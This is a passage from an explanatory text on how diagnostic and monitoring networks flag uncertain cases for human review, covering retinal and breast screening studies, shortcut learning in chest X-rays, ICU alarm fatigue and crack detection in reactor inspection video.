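Lowering the threshold from 0.50 to 0.20 finds ten more people with the disease but adds 79 unnecessary referrals for each of them. Lowering it from 0.05 to 0.01 finds only two more and adds 1,485 unnecessary referrals for each. Overall accuracy does not show this trade-off, because a system that sent all 10,000 people home would be correct for 99% of them.

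The maximum class probability (MCP) can also mislead when a disease is rare. If 1% of the people screened have the disease and the network gives one patient a 20% probability of having it, its output is "healthy" with an MCP of 0.80. That looks fairly confident, but she is 20 times as likely to be ill as the average person screened. If only cases with an MCP near 0.5 are deferred to a doctor, she will not be referred.

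A clinic can derive the threshold from costs. If a review by a doctor costs C_review, a missed case costs C_miss, and the doctor recognises a share r of the cases she sees, a referral is worthwhile when

p(x) × r × C_miss > C_review

If missing a case is 100 times as bad as a review, and the doctor recognises 80% of cases, the threshold for referral is a probability of 1/(0.8 × 100), or 0.0125. The calculation needs calibrated probabilities as well as a good ranking. If the network reports half of each patient's real risk, the ranking stays the same, but the clinic sends home patients whose real risk is as high as 0.025, twice the intended limit.

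### Referring uncertain retinal photographs

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes, and doctors can detect it in photographs of the back of the eye. *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection* (Leibig, Allken and colleagues, 2017) tested whether a network could identify the photographs it was likely to misclassify. The study used dropout sampling and measured uncertainty as the standard deviation of the results. One healthy eye, for example, received an average probability of disease of 0.68 with a standard deviation of 0.27. The average was wrong, but the photograph would have been referred to a doctor because the standard deviation was high. Sampling took about 200 milliseconds per photograph, which is fast enough for a clinic.

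They trained networks on photographs from a public Kaggle competition and tested them on 53,576 others and on the separate Messidor collection. They then removed the most uncertain photographs, as if referring them to a doctor, and measured performance on the rest. The AUROC here measures how well the network ranks diseased eyes above healthy ones, not how well it ranks its own errors.

| Test photographs and disease | No referral | 10% referred | 20% referred | 30% referred |
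|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle, mild or worse | 0.889 | 0.898 | 0.908 | 0.918 |
| Kaggle, moderate or worse | 0.927 | 0.938 | 0.947 | 0.956 |
| Messidor, moderate or worse | 0.955 | 0.965 | 0.973 | 0.978 |

Performance rose steadily with the share of photographs referred. On Messidor, the networks met the UK screening programme's minimum of 85% sensitivity and 80% specificity without any referrals. Sensitivity is the share of diseased people a test finds, and specificity is the share of healthy people it clears. On the Kaggle photographs, the networks sometimes had to refer up to 30% to meet British standards. These figures cover only the photographs the networks kept, and the diagnosis of the others depends on the doctor.

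The network's uncertainty also tended to be higher in cases that a doctor might find ambiguous, such as patients with one diseased eye and one healthy eye. With the cut-off at a standard deviation of 0.2, photographs of these patients made up nearly 20% of those referred and about 8% of the rest, although the network processed only one eye at a time.

Ordinary softmax probabilities did much worse. For mild disease, referring up to about 30% of the photographs by softmax uncertainty worked worse than referring the same number at random. Bernhardt and colleagues found that no method consistently beat the MCP on mostly medical images, but they measured how well a score ranks a network's errors. Leibig and colleagues measured how well the network separated diseased from healthy eyes among the photographs that were not referred, so the two findings may not conflict. The retinal result is good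 evidence that dropout sampling helped these networks, but weaker evidence that a clinic always needs it.

Dropout uncertainty did not reliably flag unfamiliar images. When Leibig and colleagues gave the networks ordinary photographs of objects and animals, the uncertainty overlapped with that for real retinal photographs, particularly on the harder task, because the networks were already uncertain about many real eyes. A separate network, trained to reconstruct the features of retinal photographs, was much less accurate on the ordinary photographs, so its reconstruction error could have been used to detect them.

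### IDx-DR and its "insufficient quality" output

IDx-DR, which also detects diabetic retinopathy, works without a doctor reading the photographs. It first checks whether the focus, colour balance, exposure and area of retina in view are good enough, and then looks for disease. If a photograph fails, the operator learns within seconds whether the problem is the field of view or the image quality, and can take another or use drops to widen the pupil.

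Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested IDx-DR at ten primary care sites in the United States. Existing clinic staff took the photographs after four hours of training. An independent reading centre judged the same patients from wider, three-dimensional photographs and from scans that show swelling in the retina. The table compares the system's output with the reading centre's judgement for the 852 patients who had both. In the table, "disease" means retinopathy that is worse than mild.

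| Output of IDx-DR | Patients with the disease | Patients without it |
|---|---|---|
| Disease detected | 173 | 65 |
| Disease not detected | 25 | 556 |
| Insufficient image quality | 10 | 23 |

After statistical adjustment, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity 90.7%. An almost identical system had reached 97% sensitivity in a laboratory study, where experts judged the same photographs that the software received. In the trial, the experts could see more of the retina than the software's photographs showed.

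The system failed silently on the 25 patients in the second row. Their photographs passed the quality check, so there was no sign that the result was wrong. Most of these patients did not have sight-threatening disease, since the system detected 37 of the 38 patients who did.

An "insufficient quality" result protects patients only if the clinic follows it up. Of the 33 patients with this result (last row), 10 had the disease, a slightly higher share than among the others. If the clinic refers all 33, 183 of the 208 patients with the disease (88%) reach an eye doctor. If it treats the result as "nothing found", only 173 (83%) do.

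The trial recruited extra people at higher risk, and about 24% of the patients had the disease. In a clinic where 5% have it, the same sensitivity and specificity would give about 44 correct referrals and 88 unnecessary ones per 1,000 patients, so two out of three people referred would not have the disease.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized IDx-DR in 2018, partly because of these results. It was the first diagnostic AI system that the agency allowed to work without a clinician also interpreting the image. The trial's targets, which the company had discussed with the FDA in advance, were a sensitivity above 85% and a specificity above 82.5%. The developers locked the software before the trial, so they could not adjust it to the results. They also reported that the system gave a usable answer for 96.1% of patients, and found no significant effect of age, sex, race, ethnicity,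 blood sugar, the state of the eye's lens or the clinic on sensitivity.

The authorization covers adults aged 22 or over who have diabetes and have not previously been diagnosed with retinopathy. This restriction resembles a driving system's operational design domain, but a clinic can check a patient's age and history more easily than a car can check the weather. The trial targets describe average performance before release, so they don't provide a confidence score for an individual patient or show whether performance changes after a clinic buys a new camera.

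According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, the manufacturer reports that more than 1,000 clinics have used the system. The manufacturer also accepts liability by contract, which the review describes as exceptional.

### Retinal screening in ordinary clinics

In Thailand, nurses photographed patients' eyes and assessed the pictures before sending them to an ophthalmologist. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues watched staff at eleven Thai clinics use Google's retinal screening system and interviewed the nurses. They found that conditions in the clinics affected the system's performance and the nurses' work. They also reported that nurses varied in how well they could assess the photographs themselves, so a nurse could not always take over when the software failed.

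A photograph too poor to grade can't count as evidence of a healthy eye, so either the nurse takes another or the patient has to see a specialist, which may mean a long journey and a day without pay. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a later Thai study, included ungradable photographs among its grounds for referral, along with signs of disease and poor eyesight, and referred 2,412 of 7,651 patients (31.5%). Retina specialists also checked every photograph as a safety measure, so the results don't show what would happen if the software were used alone.

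*The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care* reports that software tested in Danish primary care identified healthy patients well but produced many false positives. It gives results with and without the poor photographs, to show how much a clinic could gain by catching bad pictures while the patient is still there. False positives remained a problem in both sets. The study also notes that there is no universally accepted minimum sensitivity or specificity for this kind of screening.

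### Learning when the doctor is more accurate

Referring an uncertain case to a doctor helps only if the doctor is more likely than the network to be right about it. The same images may be hard for both, and a doctor may do worse than the network even when the network's confidence is low. To address this, Google researchers developed CoDoC, a system that learns from past cases when to rely on a diagnostic network and when to rely on clinicians.

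CoDoC learns from past cases, using the network's confidence score, the clinicians' opinion and the correct diagnosis for each one. If the network was right 70% of the time in some range of scores and clinicians were right 85% of the time, CoDoC should defer new cases in that range to a clinician. It should accept the network's answer in a range where the network was right 97% of the time and clinicians 93%. The score doesn't have to be calibrated, because CoDoC learns from the past cases how often the network was right in each range. But it needs enough cases in each range, and the results may no longer apply if the network, the clinicians or the patients change.

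*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (2023) compares CoDoC with a UK breast-screening programme in which two readers examine each case and an arbitrator settles disagreements. CoDoC had 25% fewer false positives at the same rate of missed cancers, and reduced the clinicians' workload by 66%. Google DeepMind (2023) describes the settings as hypothetical and the mammograms as an existing, anonymised dataset. The figures therefore show what CoDoC would have done with recorded opinions, and don't account for any change in how doctors read when they receive only difficult cases.

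Whether the AI or the physician reads the image first also matters. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* compares four arrangements for finding signs of acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure, on chest X-rays.

| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Physician alone | 0.808 |
| Physician first, network if the physician is unsure | 0.824 |
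| Network alone | 0.847 |
| Network first, physician if the network is unsure | 0.869 |

In the best arrangement, the network could decide up to 79% of cases by itself. A likely reason for the difference is that the more accurate reader handled most of the cases. However, the margins of error overlap, and the advantage over the network alone is only about two percentage points.

Another approach trains a system to defer patients to a doctor instead of adding a threshold afterwards. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, added uncertainty estimates to such a system. In detecting fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays, it deferred 36% of patients, while a version without the estimates deferred 69% to reach the same diagnostic performance. In some tests, the diagnostic model gave many patients a wrong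 diagnosis with high confidence, and a simple threshold on uncertainty would not refer those patients to a doctor.

### A network that recognises the hospital

A network may be confidently wrong because it has learned something that predicts the disease in its training data but isn't a sign of the disease. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai, 1.2% from the NIH and 1.0% from Indiana.

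A network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH reached an AUROC of 0.931 for pneumonia on new X-rays from the same two places, but ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without looking at the lungs, gives 0.861. When Zech and colleagues tested the network on each hospital's X-rays separately, so that telling the hospitals apart couldn't help, its AUROC was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. It was 0.815 in Indiana, but this figure is uncertain because the Indiana data had only 39 cases of pneumonia.

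Networks can easily tell which hospital an X-ray came from. One that Zech and colleagues trained to do this was correct for 99.95% of the NIH X-rays and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. Each hospital has its own equipment and habits, such as where staff place the metal marker that shows left or right.

Researchers tested whether networks use the hospital as a clue to pneumonia by building training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When pneumonia was ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the trained network did better on new X-rays with the same imbalance than a network trained on equal rates, but it did no better on X-rays from Indiana. This is good evidence that the network used the hospital as a clue.

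Such a clue makes errors hard to detect. If a network has learned that NIH patients hardly ever have pneumonia, it can give an NIH patient who does have it a very low probability. A deferral rule would treat this as a confident "healthy" prediction and not refer the patient to a doctor. Dropout sampling or an ensemble may not help, since every version of the network could have learned the same clue. Measuring the X-ray's distance from the training data may not help either, because the X-ray is similar to those the network was trained on.

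The predicted probabilities also became inaccurate when a network was used at a different hospital. On a plot of actual against predicted rates of pneumonia, a perfectly calibrated network has a slope of 1, but the slopes ranged from 0.047 to 10.4. A hospital that set its referral threshold using another hospital's probabilities could therefore refer far too many patients or far too few.

### Patients hidden inside an average

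A network can also do badly on one group of patients without lowering its average performance much. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues call this hidden stratification, because the labels in the data don't distinguish the groups (*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, 2019).

Their most striking case is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a chest drain, a tube that is easy to see on an X-ray. In a widely used public dataset, 80% of the test X-rays with a pneumothorax showed a drain. A network trained on this dataset had an AUROC of 0.87 for pneumothorax overall, but 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. It was therefore worse at finding patients who still needed help than those whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated.

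A much better network for detecting hip fractures had the same problem. It found 98.1% of fractures overall but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. Subtle fractures made up 6% of the 643 fractures but about a third of the misses. Doctors are also more likely to overlook subtle fractures, so they would most need the software's help with these.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did not test confidence scores, but these scores are unlikely to reveal such errors reliably. If a network relies on the drain as a sign of pneumothorax, it may confidently classify an X-ray without one as healthy. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that more general alarms, based on an image's distance from the training data, detect stark outliers but struggle with slight differences in how a scanner produced the image, even when these make the network less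 accurate.

Developers have a better chance of finding weak groups before release. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to do so:

- Experts list the important subgroups in advance and label them in the test data. This misses any group that nobody thought of.
- A radiologist looks through the network's errors for a pattern. This is how they noticed the missing drains, but a reviewer can overlook a rare group.
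- Software sorts the test images into clusters by their internal features and compares the error rates. In the pneumothorax data, 84% of the cases in the cluster with few errors had drains, compared with 17% in the cluster with many. The method found no useful separation in a set of bone and joint X-rays.

Developers can't always use hospital records to find where a network fails, because the records may not include the relevant characteristic. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that failures often concentrate in technical, anatomical or demographic groups that don't match the information developers have. If developers do find a group where the network performs poorly, a clinic can send every case in that group to a doctor regardless of the confidence score, as long as it can recognise those cases when they come in.

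### Breast screening with AI triage

Many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, although most show no cancer. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* identifies three ways to add AI. It can act as an independent second reader, triage cases by deciding how much human reading each one gets, or show radiologists marks on the images while they read. Triage is the closest of these to deferral, and several large studies have tested it.

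*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. The software was made by Vara, whose staff took part in the study. It tagged mammograms that it rated highly unsuspicious as "normal". If it rated a mammogram highly suspicious but a radiologist judged it clear, a "safety net" alert marked the suspicious area and asked the radiologist to look again. Radiologists read all other mammograms as usual, without advice from the software.

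Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, after adjustment for differences between the groups. With the software, they recalled slightly fewer women for further tests, 37.4 per 1,000 instead of 38.3. More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that has not spread into surrounding tissue and may never do so. The study was not randomised, and radiologists chose for each case whether to use the software, so the adjustment may not have removed every difference.

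The software tagged 56.7% of all mammograms as normal. Radiologists still read them and found 45 cancers among the 262,055 women, about 1.7 per 10,000. If the programme had relied on the tag alone, it would have missed these 45, or 1.6% of the 2,881 cancers it detected. The true number of misses may be higher, because the count leaves out cancers that the radiologists missed too. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the mammograms tagged as normal, the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without the software, and the recall rate 15% lower.

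The Swedish MASAI trial provides stronger evidence, because it randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or ordinary screening and then followed them. In the AI-supported group, software marked suspicious areas on mammograms and determined whether one or two radiologists read each one. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of the last round. Screening missed some of these cancers, while others grew later.

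| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was not much worse, and it did. AI-supported screening still missed about one cancer in five by this measure. The trial doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the triage and how much from the marks. It also doesn't show that software can safely clear women without a radiologist, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram.

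Dutch researchers have tested a rule that would let software assess a mammogram alone, but only when it is certain. *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes the work by Sarah Verboom and colleagues. Their software gives each mammogram a probability of cancer and a separate uncertainty, based on the entropy of the probability for the most suspicious area. If the uncertainty is high, two radiologists read the mammogram. Otherwise the software decides whether to recall the woman.

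The researchers chose the thresholds on one half of 41,469 past mammograms and tested the rule on the other half. The software classified 38% of cases as certain. Its AUROC for cancer was 0.96 on those cases and 0.87 on the uncertain ones, so the uncertainty measure identified the cases it classified less accurately. The combined system detected 6.6 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 6.7 for two radiologists, and recalled almost the same number of women.

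The rule missed one cancer that the radiologists had caught, a ductal carcinoma in situ that the software cleared with high confidence. The two radiologists had disagreed about this case before an arbitrator recalled the woman. A deferral threshold strict enough to prevent every such error would send most cases back to radiologists. The software would also have made 19% of the recall decisions without a radiologist, and Verboom noted that most women prefer at least one radiologist to read their mammogram. The study used old mammograms, and she called for a trial in clinical practice.

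### Whether doctors follow wrong advice

Deferral and triage rely on doctors judging a case independently of the software. If they accept its answer, their review adds little. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* warns that seeing an AI result can bias radiologists without their noticing, while senior radiologists may give more weight to their own judgement. Either tendency can cause errors.

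In PRAIM, radiologists saw the safety-net alert in 2,233 cases that they had judged clear. They rejected about half of the alerts and accepted 1,077. Further discussion with colleagues ruled out about half of the accepted alerts, and the rest led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Doctors found no cancer in the other 337 women recalled. But 38% of the recalls that followed an alert led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with about 15% of all recalls in the study, so accepting the alerts was reasonable on average.

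The "normal" tag poses the opposite risk, that radiologists pay less attention to a case because the software has cleared it. They spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms tagged "normal" and 30 seconds on those without a tag or an alert. Some of that difference is expected, because clear mammograms are easier to read. A better test is to compare the tagged mammograms with those that the software also rated as normal but for which neither radiologist used the AI viewer.

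| Mammograms rated normal by the software | At least one radiologist used the AI viewer | Neither did |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Discussed with colleagues | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Recalled | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Biopsies per 10,000 | 5.3 | 8.0 |
| Cancers found per 10,000 | 1.3 | 2.3 |

Radiologists who used the viewer raised doubts about as often as the others, so they did not simply follow the tag. However, they found 20 cancers, compared with about 36 expected at the other group's rate. The tag may have caused them to overlook some, but the numbers are small enough that chance could explain the gap, and radiologists may have used the viewer more for easy cases. Even a loss of 16 cancers would be much smaller than the overall gain of about 260 additional cancers among the 260,739 women in the AI group.

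Radiologists in the UK also overruled AI. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports on the GEMINI study, in which software flagged 1,345 cases, or 12.4% of the total, for an additional human review. Senior readers dismissed more than half of these after looking at the women's earlier mammograms, which the software had not used. They recalled 55 women, 11 of whom had cancer. With a stricter threshold, the software would have flagged 896 cases and found 10 of the 11 cancers. Finding the last cancer therefore required 449 additional reviews, although most reviews took no longer than an ordinary reading.

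These readers were specialists who had older images to compare and knew that most flags were false. A nurse or family doctor with less experience reading such images might find it harder to disagree with the software. PRAIM doesn't show whether displaying a confidence score would help, because its radiologists saw a tag or an alert, not a number. A score could lead them to check doubtful answers more carefully, but could also make them more likely to accept a confident error. To separate these effects, researchers would have to give doctors the same cases with and without the score, including some in which the software gives a wrong answer a high score.

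## Continuous monitoring of patients and industrial plants

A network that monitors a patient in bed or a machine in a plant receives a new picture at least once a second, whereas a network in a screening programme receives each mammogram only once. The monitoring network makes tens of thousands of decisions a day, almost all of them on pictures that show nothing wrong.

### False alarms over a day

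Suppose a network checks a patient once a second, and each time has a 1 in 1,000 chance of flagging an emergency that isn't there. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the expected number of false alarms is

86,400 × 0.001 ≈ 86 a day

This error rate would give a test that judges each person once a specificity of 99.9%, better than the 98.5% in the Swedish breast-screening trial. But on a ward with 20 patients, it causes more than one false alarm a minute. If each patient has a real emergency once in ten days, staff hear 864 false alarms for every real one.

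As in a car, the software can wait for several flags in a row before it sounds the alarm. If the errors were independent, two false flags in a row would occur about once in 12 days, and three in a row about once in 32 years. But a shadow or a blanket that causes a false flag usually stays for a while. If each false flag had an 80% chance of being followed by another in the next second, and the overall rate stayed at 1 in 1,000, there would be about 17 runs of false flags a day, lasting five seconds on average.

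The table counts each run as one alarm. The last column assumes that the network has a 90% chance of flagging each second of a real emergency, independently of the other seconds.

| Flags required in a row | False alarms a day, independent errors | False alarms a day, errors in runs | Average time to detect an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 | 17 | 1.1 s |
| 3 | 0.0001 | 11 | 3.7 s |
| 10 | Practically none | 2.3 | 19 s |
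| 30 | Practically none | 0.03 | 226 s |

When errors come in runs, requiring three flags in a row removes only about a third of the false alarms. Requiring 30 in a row removes nearly all of them but takes almost four minutes to detect an emergency, because a single missed second restarts the count. A rule that tolerates some misses works better. An alarm that sounds when 20 of the last 30 seconds are flagged gives a false alarm about once in four days and detects an emergency after about 22 seconds.

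The network can also miss several seconds in a row. If a blanket hides the patient throughout an emergency, the network may flag none of those seconds, and then no rule for combining flags will help.

### Alarm fatigue in intensive care

Hospitals have had this problem for years with bedside monitors that use no cameras. These track the heart's electrical activity (the electrocardiogram, or ECG), blood pressure, breathing and blood oxygen. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm in five intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound, which is 187 a day for each occupied bed, or about one every eight minutes.

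Four nurse scientists judged 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm and found that 88.8% were false. Even true alarms often required no treatment. Of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to treat. The monitor caused some false alarms by misreading a weak signal in one ECG lead, although other leads showed the heartbeat clearly. Movement such as brushing teeth can also set off an alarm. The nurses judged only alarms, so the study doesn't show how many abnormal rhythms the monitors missed.

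Clinicians who hear so many alarms stop reacting to them, which is known as alarm fatigue. The habit forms easily because almost nine in ten of the rhythm alarms in this sample were false. Drew and colleagues describe a hospital patient who died in 2010 after several low heart rate alarms that nobody on the unit remembered hearing. US federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

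Training nurses slightly improves how they respond to alarms. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, nurses responded effectively to 38.9% of alarms before they received a manual and 46.9% afterwards. An effective response meant checking the alarm and then dealing with its cause or telling a doctor. Other responses included silencing an alarm without finding out why it had sounded.

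Alarms are less frequent outside intensive care, but many are still false. *The Usability of Continuous Monitoring Devices With Deterioration Alerting Systems*, a 2026 review, found fewer than five alarms per patient per day in 11 of the 15 studies that counted them. More than 40% of alarms were false in seven of the 12 studies that reported the share.

### Attempts to suppress false heart alarms

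*The PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology Challenge 2015* (Clifford, Silva and colleagues, 2015) describes a 2015 public competition for researchers to write software that recognises false alarms. The organisers supplied 1,250 recordings, each with one alarm for a life-threatening heart rhythm. They let competitors study 750 and kept 500 hidden for testing. According to *Computational approaches to alleviate alarm fatigue in intensive care medicine*, the recordings contained ECG, blood pressure, pulse and breathing signals, so the task did not involve vision.

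Experts had labelled each alarm true or false using definitions that already require several abnormal beats in a row. According to *Reduction of false alarms in the intensive care unit*, an extremely slow heartbeat means five consecutive beats at a rate below 40 a minute, and an extremely fast one means 17 consecutive beats at a rate above 140. At those limits, either run of beats lasts about seven seconds.

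The software could compare one signal with another. If the ECG goes flat while the blood pressure still rises and falls with each beat, the heart hasn't stopped, and a loose electrode is more likely. All the entries also estimated signal quality. According to *Machine Learning and Decision Support in Critical Care*, the winners suppressed 88% of the false alarms but also 8% of the true ones. With an extra 30 seconds of signal after the alarm, the figures were 80% and 1%.

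The table applies these rates to 1,000 alarms, 88.8% of them false, as in San Francisco. The mix of rhythms there was different, so the table is only an illustration.

| Filter | False alarms left | True alarms lost | Share of remaining alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 888 | 0 | 11% |
| Immediate | 107 | 9 | 49% |
| After 30 more seconds | 178 | 1 | 38% |

Either filter would make alarms far more believable. But each true alarm that a filter suppresses becomes a silent failure, possibly for a patient whose heart has stopped. Waiting 30 seconds avoids suppressing most of these true alarms, though the delay could harm such a patient. The slower filter also let more false alarms through, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of waiting. An immediate filter set to suppress fewer alarms might also have lost fewer true ones.

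### Cameras that watch patients

Cameras can take some measurements without touching the patient and capture events that bedside monitors don't record, such as a patient climbing out of bed. Most work on camera monitoring is still at an early stage.

The 2026 study *Camera-based respiratory rate monitoring in unmodified neonatal intensive care* measured the breathing of newborn babies in a UK hospital. The camera gave a valid measurement 60% of the time, and on average it differed from the bedside monitor by less than two breaths a minute. Using both raised the share of time with a valid measurement from about 58% to 75%, and for 40% of the time the two measurements could be checked against each other.

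The camera and the monitor were without a valid measurement at the same time in 25% of cases, compared with about 17% if they had failed independently. Both gave fewer valid measurements when babies breathed slowly, which is also when a warning may matter most. The study did not test alarms or the detection of apnoea, in which breathing stops, so it gives no false-alarm rate.

Other systems try to prevent falls. A depth camera measures the distance to each point in the room, and vision software alerts a nurse when the patient seems to be getting out of bed. Some systems protect privacy by showing the nurse only a stick figure or a blurred outline. In *Attitudes Towards Remote Monitoring for Falls Prevention*, a 2026 review, a fifth of the studies covered automated video systems, and all of these were small pilots.

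Two further projects aim to detect conditions that develop slowly. A Dutch group is testing a camera on a ward for patients recovering from heart surgery, to detect early signs that they are getting worse. *Promoting User Involvement to Foster Technological Citizenship in the Digitizing Healthcare Domain* reports that 40% of unexpected hospital deaths occur on ordinary wards, where staff may not recognise a complication in time. *Harnessing the Power of Technology to Transform Delirium Severity Measurement*, a 2025 study plan, proposes filming intensive care patients day and night for at least 72 hours. Software will analyse their faces, posture and sleep for signs of delirium, a state of acute confusion. Staff, relatives and patients can stop the recording, so any alarm based on it would have gaps.

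For slow changes like these, software could average its results over minutes or hours, which would remove many brief false flags with little downside. That doesn't work for a fall or apnoea. *Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care*, a 2026 review covering both cameras and other signals, found only limited evidence from use in hospitals that AI monitoring reduces illness or deaths.

### Crack detection in reactor inspection video

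Heat and radiation keep people away from the inside of a nuclear reactor, so technicians check videos of its underwater surfaces for cracks, which can lead to leaks. Purdue University's *System uses ‘deep learning’ to detect cracks in nuclear reactors* (2017) cites a count of 99 major nuclear incidents worldwide between 1952 and 2010, 19 of which involved cracking or leaking.

Fu-Chen Chen and Mohammad Jahanshahi of Purdue developed a vision network for this task, called NB-CNN. The cracks are tiny and faint, and Chen and Jahanshahi (2018), in *Video-based crack detection using deep learning*, explain that scratches, welds and grinding marks make them harder to detect. The system works in three steps:

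1. A network examines small overlapping patches of each video frame and scores them as crack or no crack. It learned from about 300,000 patches.
2. Software follows each suspicious mark from frame to frame as the camera moves.
3. A statistical method called naive Bayes combines the evidence from all the frames and discards marks that are probably not cracks.

In its general form, naive Bayes multiplies the odds that a mark is a crack by a ratio for each frame:

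final odds = initial odds × r_1 × r_2 × … × r_n

Here r_i is how many times more likely the network's score for frame i is if the mark is a crack than if it is harmless. Suppose that only one suspicious mark in 1,000 is a crack, and that each frame gives a ratio of 4. The odds that the mark is a crack are about even after five frames and about 65 to 1 after eight. If a shadow hides the crack in one frame and the ratio there is 0.5, the odds are halved, whereas a rule requiring several flags in a row would restart its count.

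The method is called naive because it treats the frames as independent evidence. A scratch that looks like a crack in one frame will probably look like one in the next, so the calculation can overstate the probability of a crack. The moving camera helps by showing the mark from different angles and in different light.

NB-CNN detected 98.3% of the cracks with 0.1 false positives per frame. At 30 frames a second, that is three a second, or 10,800 an hour. Many would be the same mark in successive frames. If each false mark stayed in view for ten seconds, a technician would have 36 places to check per hour of video. That workload may be acceptable, because the technician can replay the recording and nobody has to act within seconds. Engineers can therefore set a low threshold and accept more false alarms to miss fewer cracks.

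The evidence comes from only 20 videos. Purdue Research Foundation's *Remote Image Analysis for Crack Detection*, a page offering the technology for licensing, calls them nuclear power plant inspection videos, but Purdue University says they show underwater specimens that represent plant components. The results are promising but don't show how often the system would miss a crack in a working reactor. The licensing page rates the technology's readiness at 5 out of 9, which generally means developers have tested it in realistic conditions but not in regular use.

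Later researchers applied similar methods to other parts of the nuclear industry. *Automated detection of corrosion in used nuclear fuel dry storage canisters* (2020) divides photographs of metal spent-fuel containers into tiles, classifies each tile with a network and then applies a rule to reach a result for the whole image. One aim is to reduce inspectors' radiation dose. *Using Deep Learning to Automate the Detection of Flaws in Nuclear Fuel* (2021) uses ultrasonic scans of the channels that hold a reactor's fuel instead of camera images.

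*Robotic surface exploration with vision and tactile sensing for cracks detection* (2023) adds a tactile sensor to a camera, because cameras can fail in poor light or when radiation adds noise to the picture. The camera finds possible cracks, and a robot then touches each one to confirm it or reject it as a false alarm. But the robot touches only the places the camera has flagged, so it can't find a crack that the camera missed.

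### The nuclear example in failure-detection papers

Papers on failure detection sometimes mention nuclear plants to motivate their work. Corbière and colleagues, who introduced ConfidNet, list "nuclear power plant monitoring" with autonomous driving and medical diagnosis as uses where errors have serious consequences. For the nuclear example, they cite Linda, Vollmer and Manic (2009), *Neural Network Based Intrusion Detection System for Critical Infrastructures*, which is unrelated to vision.

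That paper describes a neural network that examines traffic on an industrial site's computer network for signs of hacking. The researchers recorded traffic at a real site, summarised it in short windows, and trained the neural network with randomly generated intrusions. In their test on new data, it detected every intrusion and gave no false alarms. The neural network monitors a continuous stream of data packets, not pictures.

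*Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models*, the 2020 follow-up, is more specific and lists nuclear plant monitoring among "critical visual-recognition applications". Corbière's thesis also cites the intrusion paper. The cited source doesn't support the example, as with the claim that a Tesla mistook a trailer for the sky. The mistake doesn't affect ConfidNet's results. Chen and Jahanshahi's crack detector, published two years before the first ConfidNet paper, would have been a suitable source, although it inspects recorded video rather than monitoring a running plant. Zhu and colleagues avoid the problem by naming medicine, driving and robotics instead.

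### Monitoring the patient and monitoring the network

The phrase "nuclear power plant monitoring" can make two kinds of software easy to confuse. A crack detector monitors the plant, and its alarm means that something may be wrong with the metal. ConfidNet and the run-time monitors in cars instead check another network and warn when its output may be wrong.

A hospital could use one network to monitor a patient and separate software to check that network. Staff would have to respond differently to each combination of the two systems' outputs.

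| Network watching the patient | Software checking the network | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency | No warning | Go to the patient at once |
| Emergency | Warning | Go to the patient, and check the camera too |
| No emergency | No warning | Continue as usual |
| No emergency | Warning | Watch the patient some other way until the network works again |

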